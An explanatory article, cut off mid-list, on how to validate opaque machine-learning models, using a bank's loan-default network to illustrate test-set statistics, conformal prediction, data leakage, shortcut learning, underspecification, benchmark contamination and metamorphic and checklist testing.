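# How to Validate Machine Learning Models Whose Behaviour Is Opaque

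## What it means to validate a model that cannot be read

Validating a model means gathering evidence that it is fit for a stated use. Engineers and statisticians validated simulations and forecasts long before machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks now use machine-learned models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, hospitals use them to flag scans that may show a tumour, and email services use them to catch spam. Nobody, including the people who built them, can read off what many of these models compute. A validator has to judge such a model by other means and be clear about what each of them can establish.

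### A written program and a learned model

Suppose a bank wants a computer to decide on personal loans. A programmer could write the bank's lending policy as code: refuse anyone with more than two late payments in the past year, refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of yearly income, and approve everyone else. A colleague could read the policy in the code and, if the debt limit should be 35 per cent, change one line.

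The bank decides to train a model instead. It collects the records of 200,000 loans from past years. Each record contains twelve facts from the application, such as income, debts, late payments and the amount requested, and shows whether the borrower later defaulted. The twelve facts are the model's inputs. The bank sets aside 20,000 records at random as the held-out test set, which it uses only to measure the finished model. The other 180,000 are the training data.

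The model is a small neural network. It computes 200 different weighted sums of the twelve inputs and replaces every negative sum with zero. It then repeats the operation on the 200 new numbers and combines the results into one output between 0 and 1, the estimated risk of default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.15. The weights, together with a constant in each sum, are the model's 43,001 parameters. They start as random numbers. A training procedure runs the past loans through the network, measures how far the outputs are from what happened, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

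The code of the bank's finished lending model is a few dozen lines of multiplication and addition, none of which contains a rule about late payments. Loading different parameters into the same code would give the bank a different lending policy. A reviewer could therefore find no bugs in the code and still not know who will get a loan.

The software engineering textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) compares two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its documentation cites the section of the tax code that defines the correct output. The other transcribes recordings, and its documentation can only name the task. Nobody can list in advance which output is correct for which recording, and Kästner gives this as the reason for using machine learning. Engineers ask whether such a function works well enough, on average, on some test data or inside a particular product, rather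 than whether it is correct.

### Validation, verification and specification

A specification states what a model must or must not do, precisely enough for somebody to check. Verification is checking the model against its specification. Validation is the wider task of judging whether the model is fit for use. Software engineers summarise the difference in two questions, which *Requirements Validations and Verifications* (Laplante and Kassab, 2022) credits to Boehm (1984). Lecture slides by Anderson, Pezzè and Young give them as "are we building the right software?" for validation and "are we building the software right?" for verification.

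People use "validation" and "verification" inconsistently. Many machine-learning practitioners call the data on which they tune a model during training a "validation set", which is a much narrower use of the word than the one meant here. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) reports significant inconsistencies in how the literature interprets validation, and notes that in machine learning the word often means only predictive performance on data outside the training set. Some readers take "verification" to mean mathematical proof. The review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) uses it in the more useful sense of any mechanism, formal or not, that checks a model against a set of specifications.

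Suppose the bank writes this specification:

- The output always lies between 0 and 1.
- With the other eleven inputs fixed, a higher income never raises the estimated risk.
- A change of 1 per cent in stated income never moves the estimate by more than 0.01.

It is easy to prove that a model that returns 0.08 for everybody satisfies all three clauses, but the bank would approve every applicant if it used that model.

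The obvious fix is to add a fourth clause requiring a good score on the held-out test set. That rules out the constant model, but all 200,000 records concern people whom the bank's loan officers had approved. Refused applicants appear in neither the training data nor the test set, because nobody knows how they would have repaid. A model can therefore meet all four clauses without being tested on such applicants, yet from its first day of use it will assess everyone who applies. The clauses do not cover this difference because their author was looking at the same records. The recorded outcome is also a problem, because a borrower who repays by going without heating counts as a success, and the bank may not want more such customers.

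US bank supervisors recognise the general point. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and its limitations. It warns that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. (The guidance leaves generative and agentic AI out of its scope, as too new and too changeable.)

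A model can also fail verification and still be fit for use. For example, the network might break the income clause only for applicants who earn more than ten million a year, when the bank has no such applicants. For this reason, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson want the tests and properties to correspond to something meaningful in the system that will use the model. Their University of York guidance for engineers, *Verification of the learned model*, gives the example of a self-driving car, where robustness to changes in the weather matters more than robustness to changes in image contrast.

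People disagree somewhat about how much of a learned model's behaviour anyone can specify. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) characterises learned models by what they lack, including requirements and design specifications. *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026) similarly observes that no explicit requirement states what any parameter should be, so people can assess the parameters' correctness only statistically. Kästner is less troubled, because complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and engineers have long built safe systems out of unreliable parts. The loan model gives some support to each view. Nobody can write down the correct decision for every applicant, but the income clause took one sentence. Verification can cover fragments like that clause, and the rest of the model's behaviour needs other evidence.

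A specification for a learned model must also state assumptions about the data. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the verification problem as *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that, given the assumptions *D* about the data, the model *M* has the property *P*. Wing considers the role of data perhaps the more significant difference from verifying ordinary programs. *D* has to cover both the data at hand and the unseen data on which the model will run. In the bank's case, an accurate *D* would have been "applicants whom a loan officer would have approved", and somebody might then have noticed the problem.

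### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews the philosophical literature on opacity and cites Burrell (2016) for three sources of it. The differences between these sources matter to a validator because they call for different remedies, and one source may have no remedy.

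Secrecy is the simplest kind of opacity, and disclosure would remove it. If the bank buys its model from a vendor, the contract may let the vendor withhold the code, the training data and the method. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this in its guidance but still expects the bank to work to understand the model and to monitor its results. A secret model need not be complicated. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is closed to outsiders because a company owns it, but its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow.

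A model can be opaque because the reader lacks technical skill. A loan officer who opens the file of parameters sees only decimals, and would understand little more of a program written in an unfamiliar language. Training the officer or hiring someone with the skill helps.

Complexity also makes models opaque to experts. One decision by the bank's network, which is tiny by current standards, takes 42,600 multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds would need about five days without sleep to work out the risk estimate for one applicant, and would have no better idea of why it came out high. Humphreys (2004), writing about computer simulations, introduced the notion of epistemic opacity for this problem, in which most steps of a process are not open to direct inspection. Publishing the parameters does not solve it, so a secret neural network may still be opaque because of its complexity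 after the vendor discloses it.

Even full knowledge of the network would not reveal every fault. Creel (2020), whom Doboszewski and Elder also discuss, distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how a particular run went, including its hardware and input data. If one branch of the bank enters monthly income where the others enter yearly income, the fault is in the run, and examining the network will not show it.

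The opposite of an opaque model is an interpretable one, which a person can follow from the model itself. "Interpretable" has several meanings, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) separates three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and step has a plain meaning of its own, as when one weight stands for the effect of late payments. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

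A model can have one of these and lack the others. No one can work through a weighted sum with ten thousand inputs, even though simple weighted sums are usually considered readable. Weights that are easy to read can also be misleading. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

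Post hoc explanation uses a separate method, after training, to explain an opaque model's output, for example as "refused mainly because of high debts". The explanation may be useful, but it may also be plausible and wrong, because it is not the calculation that produced the refusal.

Whether a model can be interpreted does not settle whether it is any good. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) treats validity and explainability as separate axes, which gives four combinations. For example, a short, readable lending rule may be worthless, while a network that nobody can follow can have years of good evidence behind it. People disagree about whether anyone needs to understand a model that has proved reliable, and Rudin (2019) would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions altogether.

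### What a validator may want to claim

"The loan model works" could mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another. Calculating a test score requires only the model's outputs and the right answers. Lipton infers from this that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the score does not capture.

The most modest claim is that the model is right about a certain percentage of applicants like those in the records. The bank cannot tell from this average accuracy which applicants the model gets wrong, or how bad the errors are.

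A test score is weak evidence that serious failures are rare, because the test set may contain none of them. Suppose that once in every 50,000 applications, a model approves a loan whose repayments exceed the applicant's whole income. A test set of 20,000 applications has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such case, and even if it contains one, the score will barely change. A simple filter could catch this mistake, but failures that nobody has anticipated are harder to catch.

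Sometimes a validator wants to show that no input in some region produces a fault. The income clause is such a claim, and testing cases one by one cannot establish it. If each of the twelve inputs could take a hundred values, there would be 10²⁴ possible applicants, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about 30 billion years to check them all.

A model can be right for bad reasons. Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier could learn to call everything orange a basketball and would still score well on held-out photographs, because they have the same pattern. At the bank, suppose one branch used to lend only to hospital doctors, nearly all of whom repaid. The branch code then becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but has no lasting connection with it. A model that relies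 on the branch code will also score well on the held-out loans, and the fault will appear only when the branch starts lending to other people.

The most ambitious claim is that a model will behave well in new conditions, because it concerns cases that do not exist yet. A recession, for example, may change who defaults. Distribution shift means that the cases a model handles in use differ from those in training or testing. The model itself may cause this shift. Lipton describes how people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher limits on their existing accounts while spending as before. Once applicants learn that the bank's model favours a low ratio, the ratio may no longer predict default well.

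The table pairs each claim with the evidence that could bear on it.

| Claim | As the bank might put it | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | "It is right about nine in ten applicants like our past borrowers." | Scores on a held-out test set |
| Rarity of serious failure | "It approves a ruinous loan less than once in 50,000 applications." | Tests that search for failures; long records of use |
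| Correctness for every input in a region | "Between incomes of 20,000 and 100,000, more income never raises the estimate." | Mathematical proof |
| The right reasons | "The estimate depends on ability to repay and not on the branch." | Inspection of the model's inside; post hoc explanations; an interpretable model in place of the opaque one |
| Good behaviour in new conditions | "It will still work in a recession." | Test data from other periods and places; monitoring in use |

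## Scores on data the model has not seen

The bank runs its finished network on the 20,000 loans in the held-out test set and compares each decision with what the borrower did. A decision counts as wrong if the network would have approved someone who defaulted or refused someone who repaid. Suppose 2,000 of the decisions are wrong, an error rate of 10 per cent. The bank would like to conclude that the network will also be wrong about 10 per cent of future applicants. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how many test loans there are, where they came from and what the bank has already used them for.

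### How many cases a score needs

Another 20,000 loans would have given a slightly different error rate, by luck alone. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound on the effect of luck. Write *p* for the true error rate, meaning the share of mistakes over an unlimited supply of similar loans, and *p̂* for the rate measured on *n* test loans. Then, for any margin ε,

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

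The left side is the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by ε or more. To be 95 per cent confident, the bank needs the right side to be no more than 0.05, which means that *n* must be at least ln(40) / (2ε²). Since ln(40) is about 3.6889, a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) requires 3.6889 / 0.0002 loans, or 18,445 after rounding up. The bank's 20,000 loans are just enough, so it can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is between about 9 and 11 per cent. A margin of half a point requires four times as many loans, and a tenth of a point requires about 1.8 million.

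Each test loan contributes a 1 for a mistake or a 0 for a correct decision, and the bound holds for averages of such numbers however the model produced them. It therefore applies whether the network has 43,001 parameters or a trillion, and even if a vendor keeps them secret. The bound is cautious because it has to cover the least favourable error rate. If the true rate is near 10 per cent, the usual textbook approximation requires only about 3,500 loans.

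### When the bound does not apply

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the test cases are independent. Suppose the 20,000 loans went to 5,000 people, each of whom took four and either repaid them all or defaulted on them all. If the network also treats a person's four applications alike, the bank has 5,000 independent results, and its margin grows from one point to nearly two.

Dependence also causes trouble in cross-validation, where researchers split a dataset into, say, five parts, train a model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. The five models share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured evaluation errors on 2,047 public datasets and found that the usual "95 per cent" confidence intervals from cross-validation contained the true value only 55 per cent of the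 time.

The test cases must also come from the same distribution as the cases in use. The bank's do not, because they leave out refused applicants. The margin of one point is correct for applicants whom an officer would have approved, and more records of the same kind would narrow it without making it apply to all applicants. Statisticians can reweight test data to resemble the expected applicants, but only on recorded features. An officer may have based a decision on an impression from the interview that nobody recorded. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) calculate how bad a language model's performance could become for a given strength of the unrecorded factors, but the user must judge how strong those factors might be.

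Finally, the test cases must have played no part in building or choosing the model. Suppose the bank trains 100 networks, scores them all on the test set and keeps the best. If it fixed all 100 before scoring any of them, it can correct for the choice by multiplying the right side of Hoeffding's bound by 100, which raises the number of loans it needs from 18,445 to 41,471. In practice, developers look at a score, change the model and test again. Each new model then depends on the test set, so this correction is no longer valid.

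Roth measured how choosing a model by its test score changes the reported AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Choosing between configurations this way raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and raised it on 92 per cent of datasets. Training one model from ten random starting points and keeping the best score added 0.045. Most of the increase was luck, and the gain from picking a starting point disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows.

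It is harder to say how much reuse has distorted scores on well-known public test sets. Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every model was less accurate on the new set. Roth puts the loss at 11 to 14 points and attributes it to years of reuse, but Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Their explanation fits the results better because the models kept nearly the same ranking. Models overtuned to the old photographs should have fallen behind the others.

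### A range around each prediction

An error rate summarizes thousands of decisions, but a loan officer often wants to know how far to trust one prediction. Conformal prediction puts a range around each output of an opaque model and guarantees how often the ranges will contain the true value. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version.

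Suppose the bank has a second opaque model that estimates the sale price of a house offered as security, and the bank wants price ranges that contain the actual sale price 90 per cent of the time.

1. The bank sets aside 999 sold houses that the model has never seen, as calibration cases.
2. For each house it computes a score, here the difference between the estimate and the sale price, ignoring the sign.
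3. It sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest. (With *n* calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) Suppose this score is 31,000.
4. For each new house, it reports the model's estimate plus or minus 31,000.

This works because, if the new house and the other 999 come from the same source, the new house's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its price falls inside the range exactly when the rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90 per cent. This result does not depend on how the model works. It requires the cases to be exchangeable but not necessarily independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines exchangeability as every order of the cases being equally likely. A fall in house prices after the calibration sales would break that condition.

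The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but its ranges will be too wide to be useful. The same steps work for a model that assigns labels, except that they produce a set of plausible labels instead of a range. The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new houses. For a single calibration set of about a thousand cases, Angelopoulos and Bates report that the actual coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent.

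More seriously, averaging over all houses can hide the ranges' failure on a whole group. Suppose 90 per cent of the houses are in towns and 10 per cent are farms. If the ranges contain the price of every house in a town but of no farm, the coverage is still 90 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage for each group and looking at the lowest figure. The bank could also calibrate on farms separately, if it has identified them as a group and has enough farm sales.

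Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage for every kind of house, however finely described. Any method that did so for continuous data would produce ranges of infinite average width, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains. Validators can still measure how far a method falls short of this coverage, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats that measurement as essential.

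### Leakage

Even if the bank never chooses a model by its test score, the model's inputs could spoil the test. Suppose the loan records include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. The network would use this number to predict default very well on the held-out loans, but a new applicant has never had a reminder letter. This is target leakage, in which the inputs used during development contain information about the answer that is missing in real use. Researchers also use "leakage" more broadly for flaws that let a test score reflect information the model should not have had.

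Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered surveys from 17 scientific fields that together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, covered 648 papers in 30 fields. Some errors were elementary, such as having no separate test set. In the largest survey on the list, 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal outcomes had problems. The list collects surveys that found errors, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all research is affected.

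Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four prominent papers on predicting civil wars. Each paper had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method based on a weighted sum of the inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantively better in any of the four.

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that studies with more severe leakage tended to report higher accuracy. The studies may have differed in other ways too, so the review does not show how much of the difference leakage caused. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, avoided this problem by training the same kind of model on the same split of the data twice, once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake. The experiment included 600 paired comparisons across five mistakes,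 eight datasets and three kinds of model.

| Mistake | How the bank might make it | Average change in AUC, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, computed on all the data | It replaces each employer's name with the default rate of that employer's staff, test loans included | +2.42 |
| Choosing inputs by their link with the outcome, on all the data | It tries several hundred inputs and keeps the 25 that best track default, test loans included | +1.93 |
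| Copying test cases into the training data | A fifth of the test loans are also among the training loans | +1.52 |
| Rescaling inputs using all the data | It measures incomes against the average of all 200,000 borrowers | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps using all the data | It replaces missing incomes with the median of all 200,000 borrowers | −0.11 |

The mistakes that matter involve using the test cases or their outcomes. If only two borrowers worked for an employer and one of them is in the test set, that borrower's outcome makes up half of the employer's default rate, which the network receives as an input. Sharma tested this with logistic regression and meaningless random categories. The AUC rose by nearly 0.06 when each category held about two cases, and by 0.006 when each held fifty.

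Roth's much larger collection of datasets confirms that rescaling hardly matters. Choosing inputs did less harm there than in Sharma's study, inflating scores only in datasets with many inputs for their size. The results are compatible because Sharma had added at least 150 columns of random noise to every dataset. A reviewer with one day to audit a model should therefore look for duplicates and for steps that used the outcomes.

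Duplicates can be hard to find. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, describes near-identical gene-activity profiles in separate public studies, probably from the same patients. Even a researcher who trains a model on some studies and tests it on another may therefore have the same person in both the training and test data.

### Shortcuts

Shortcuts, like the branch code at the bank, can inflate a score even if nobody made a mistake in handling the data. The best-documented cases come from chest X-rays.

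In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so a model that recognised the hospital could predict much about the diagnosis from that alone. Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two places. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. When they scored the pneumonia network within each hospital, where the hospital can't help to tell patients apart,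 its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

They then built artificial sets of patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was about ten times more common at one hospital than at the other, the model scored higher on held-out images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This comparison is stronger evidence than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the true score there could have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

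During the pandemic, researchers trained similar networks to detect COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that such models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on a dataset from a single region, where the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts, also did well on held-out images from that dataset and badly on images from elsewhere.

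A treatment can be a shortcut as well. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. It did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues studied a newer model trained on images and medical reports, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of the shortcut in the model's internal layers, but the labels they relied on were poor. Three of the five images they inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

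### Equal scores, different models

If the bank trains its network twice, from different random parameters, it may get two networks that have the same error rate but disagree about applicants unlike those in the records, such as people who lose their jobs in a recession. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

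D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. All 50 had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied much more on stress tests, such as deliberately degraded photographs. They found a similar pattern in models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. These models had similar scores on images from familiar cameras but differed on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. More held-out data from the familiar cameras would not have helped anyone choose between them.

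Underspecification also weakens claims that one method beats another, because the better score may be due to a lucky random starting point. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86 per cent of papers on classifying medical images had more than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly claiming superiority. That estimate did not account for the random starting point, and including it raises the amount of evidence needed to claim superiority.

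### Benchmarks for language models

Language models are usually scored on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers train these models on text from across the web, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This overlap is called contamination. Outsiders often cannot check for it because developers seldom disclose all their training data.

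*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) checked whether models that answer questions about microscope images of tumours had training data that overlapped with their test cases. On two benchmarks, the highest published scores came from models whose training data overlapped with more than 90 per cent of the test cases. Several papers presented such scores as results on unfamiliar data without mentioning the overlap. The audit could not fully separate the effect of overlap from differences in benchmark difficulty. It detected no overlap for some other models, but could not rule it out because their training data was undisclosed or had no case numbers to compare.

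Even an uncontaminated benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures the intended thing its construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent took their questions only from datasets that happened to be easily available. (Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are soft.)

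The source of the test questions affects what a score is evidence for. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Hoeffding's bound gives a score on 500 independent questions a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many rival models. The margin applies only if the questions are a random sample of the tasks people will bring to the model, and nobody has a list of those tasks to sample from for a general-purpose model.

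### Evaluation without fresh data

The bank cannot train the model on the records in the test set. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate an opaque model without setting any records aside. The method bounds the model's excess risk, which is the average squared gap between the model's estimate and the best possible estimate from the same inputs.

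The bank would start with the house-price model's errors on its training data. It would flip the sign of each error at random, rescale the errors and add them to the model's estimates to give each house an artificial price. It would then repeatedly draw two small samples of these houses and retrain the model on each. A training procedure that readily fits artificial noise has probably fitted real noise too, and the bank can use the retrained models to calculate an upper bound on the excess risk. Earlier methods of this kind required retraining on datasets as large as the original, which would be impractical for the largest models.

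The method needs less data but makes stronger assumptions. It assumes that the training procedure finds the best fit to its data and that the model can represent the true relationship between inputs and price. Hoeffding's bound requires neither assumption. The basic version of the method also assumes that the noise does not depend on the inputs, which is doubtful for house prices and false for loans, where a yes-or-no outcome is less predictable for some applicants than for others. Someone must be able to rerun the training, so a bank that bought its model would need the vendor's help. The method also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so it would not reveal the problem with refused applicants.

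### What a good score leaves undecided

Suppose 10 per cent of the bank's past borrowers defaulted. A rule that approves everyone would then also have an error rate of 10 per cent, and Hoeffding's bound would give that rate the same margin of error as the network's. The error rate also treats refusing a customer who would have repaid and approving one who defaults as equal mistakes, although the default may cost the bank twenty times as much.

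The rule that approves everyone gets an AUC of only 0.5, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. If the network halved all its risk estimates, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. The bank, which refuses anyone above 0.15, would then start lending to people whose real risk was almost 0.30. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, for example if 15 per cent of the applicants with an estimate of 0.15 default. Zech and colleagues found that calibration varied greatly between hospitals, and Pedersen and colleagues found that a model with an AUC of 0.905 for enlarged hearts gave overconfident probabilities.

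A model can also score well without doing the task in the intended way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, because its wording indicated the answer. Their scores on the full pairs had not revealed this, and researchers discovered it by hiding one of the sentences.

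## Tests designed to make a model fail

Serious failures may be too rare to appear among 20,000 held-out loans. A tester can look for them by inventing applications the network is likely to get wrong. But nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid, so the tester has no right answer to compare with the output. Software engineers call a source of right answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

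### Testing without right answers

Metamorphic testing gets around the oracle problem by comparing a model's outputs with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in 1998, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts. A metamorphic relation has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)),

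which means that if the inputs *x* and *x*′ are related in one way, the model's outputs for them must be related in another.

The income clause in the bank's specification is a metamorphic relation. If *x*′ is a copy of application *x* with a higher income, the estimated risk for *x*′ must not be higher. Suppose the network gives an applicant with an income of 40,000 a risk of 0.14, but 0.16 when the tester raises the income to 42,000. The bank's limit is 0.15, so it would refuse the applicant because of the higher income. The tester can identify this as a fault without knowing whether the applicant would repay at either income.

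Some relations require the output to stay the same. For example, changing the branch code should not affect the estimate, so a network that had learned to favour the branch that lent to doctors would fail this test.

Metamorphic tests can also cover the refused applicants, who are missing from the held-out loans. If the bank still has their applications, it can run the income and branch tests on all of them. However, *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a testing tool, describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and the model that returns 0.08 for everybody would pass these tests too.

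A tester still has to decide which pairs of inputs to try, and random pairs can miss a rare violation. In *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) describe a more directed search. They query the opaque model on many inputs and fit a decision tree to its outputs. The tree serves as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Because a tree is a set of if-then rules, a program can calculate a pair of inputs for which the tree violates the relation. Sharma and Wehrheim then try that pair on the opaque model. If the opaque model does not violate the relation, they add its outputs to the tree's training data and search again.

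The directed search found violations in 68 of the 90 models tested, while two methods that relied more on chance found them in 58 and 42. Two of the 68 models came from a training method that is supposed to rule out such violations, and only the directed search found violations in them. It also missed violations in nine models where at least one of the other methods found them, apparently because the decision tree it used to imitate those models did so badly.

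Relations between texts are less reliable than relations between numbers, because a change that should preserve the meaning may alter it. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 relations from earlier papers and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three language models. In one test, GPT-4 judged whether one sentence followed from another, then changed its answer when the input was paraphrased. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed. Cho and colleagues examined 937 failures by hand and found that roughly four in ten or more were false alarms. The method still caught some errors that tests with labelled answers had missed.

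### Minimal pairs

The two applications in the branch test are a minimal pair, differing only in their branch code, so any difference in their outputs must come from that code.

Changing only one fact about an applicant can be hard. If the network's inputs include both income and debts as a share of income, a tester who raises the income must also lower the share, or the figures in the second application will be inconsistent. A network can also pass the branch test and still favour the same customers through another input, such as a postcode.

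Minimal pairs are particularly useful for language models, which can fail a question for many reasons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave a question-answering model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1 per cent of the time. That result alone might only show that the model could not handle the word "not". But when they swapped the names so that the man was the doctor, the error rate fell to 3.2 per cent. The pattern reversed for "secretary", with the model wrongly choosing the man 4.0 per cent of the time and the woman 60.5 per cent.

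### Behavioural checklists

Testers who write down whatever comes to mind tend to test the same few things. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed CheckList, a table with a row for each ability the task requires and a column for each type of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with obvious answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional test changes it in a way that should move the output in a known direction. A checklist for the loan model might begin like this:

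| Subject | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Refuse a loan whose repayments exceed the applicant's whole income | A rise of 1 per cent moves the estimate by no more than 0.01 | More income never raises the estimate |
| Late payments | Refuse an applicant who has missed every payment for a year | – | Another late payment never lowers the estimate |
| Branch | – | A different branch code leaves the estimate unchanged | – |
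| Amount requested | Refuse a request for a hundred times the applicant's yearly income | One extra penny leaves the decision unchanged | A larger amount never lowers the estimate |

Ribeiro and colleagues tried their method on models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. In 2019, commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed on at least 90 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A research model, BERT, failed on 84.8 per cent, although it had correctly classified 91.5 per cent of the held-out sentences that contained a negation. These figures are weak evidence about current models.

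The method also helped people find more faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, while those given the list of abilities and a tool for generating sentences found 6.2. A Microsoft team that had already tested its commercial model extensively found many new bugs in a session of about five hours.

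A checklist covers only what its writers thought of. The commercial models passed simple fairness tests by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the models could still be unfair in ways such simple tests don't detect.

### Searching for failures

Testers can use a program to search for failures that nobody has listed. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) review such programs for aircraft, self-driving cars and other machines, which engineers usually test in simulation. The programs treat the machine as a black box that they can run but not look into. Write *x* for a situation and *p*(*x*) for how likely it is in real use. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

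- **Falsification** means finding any *x* in which the system breaks its specification.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** means finding the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*).
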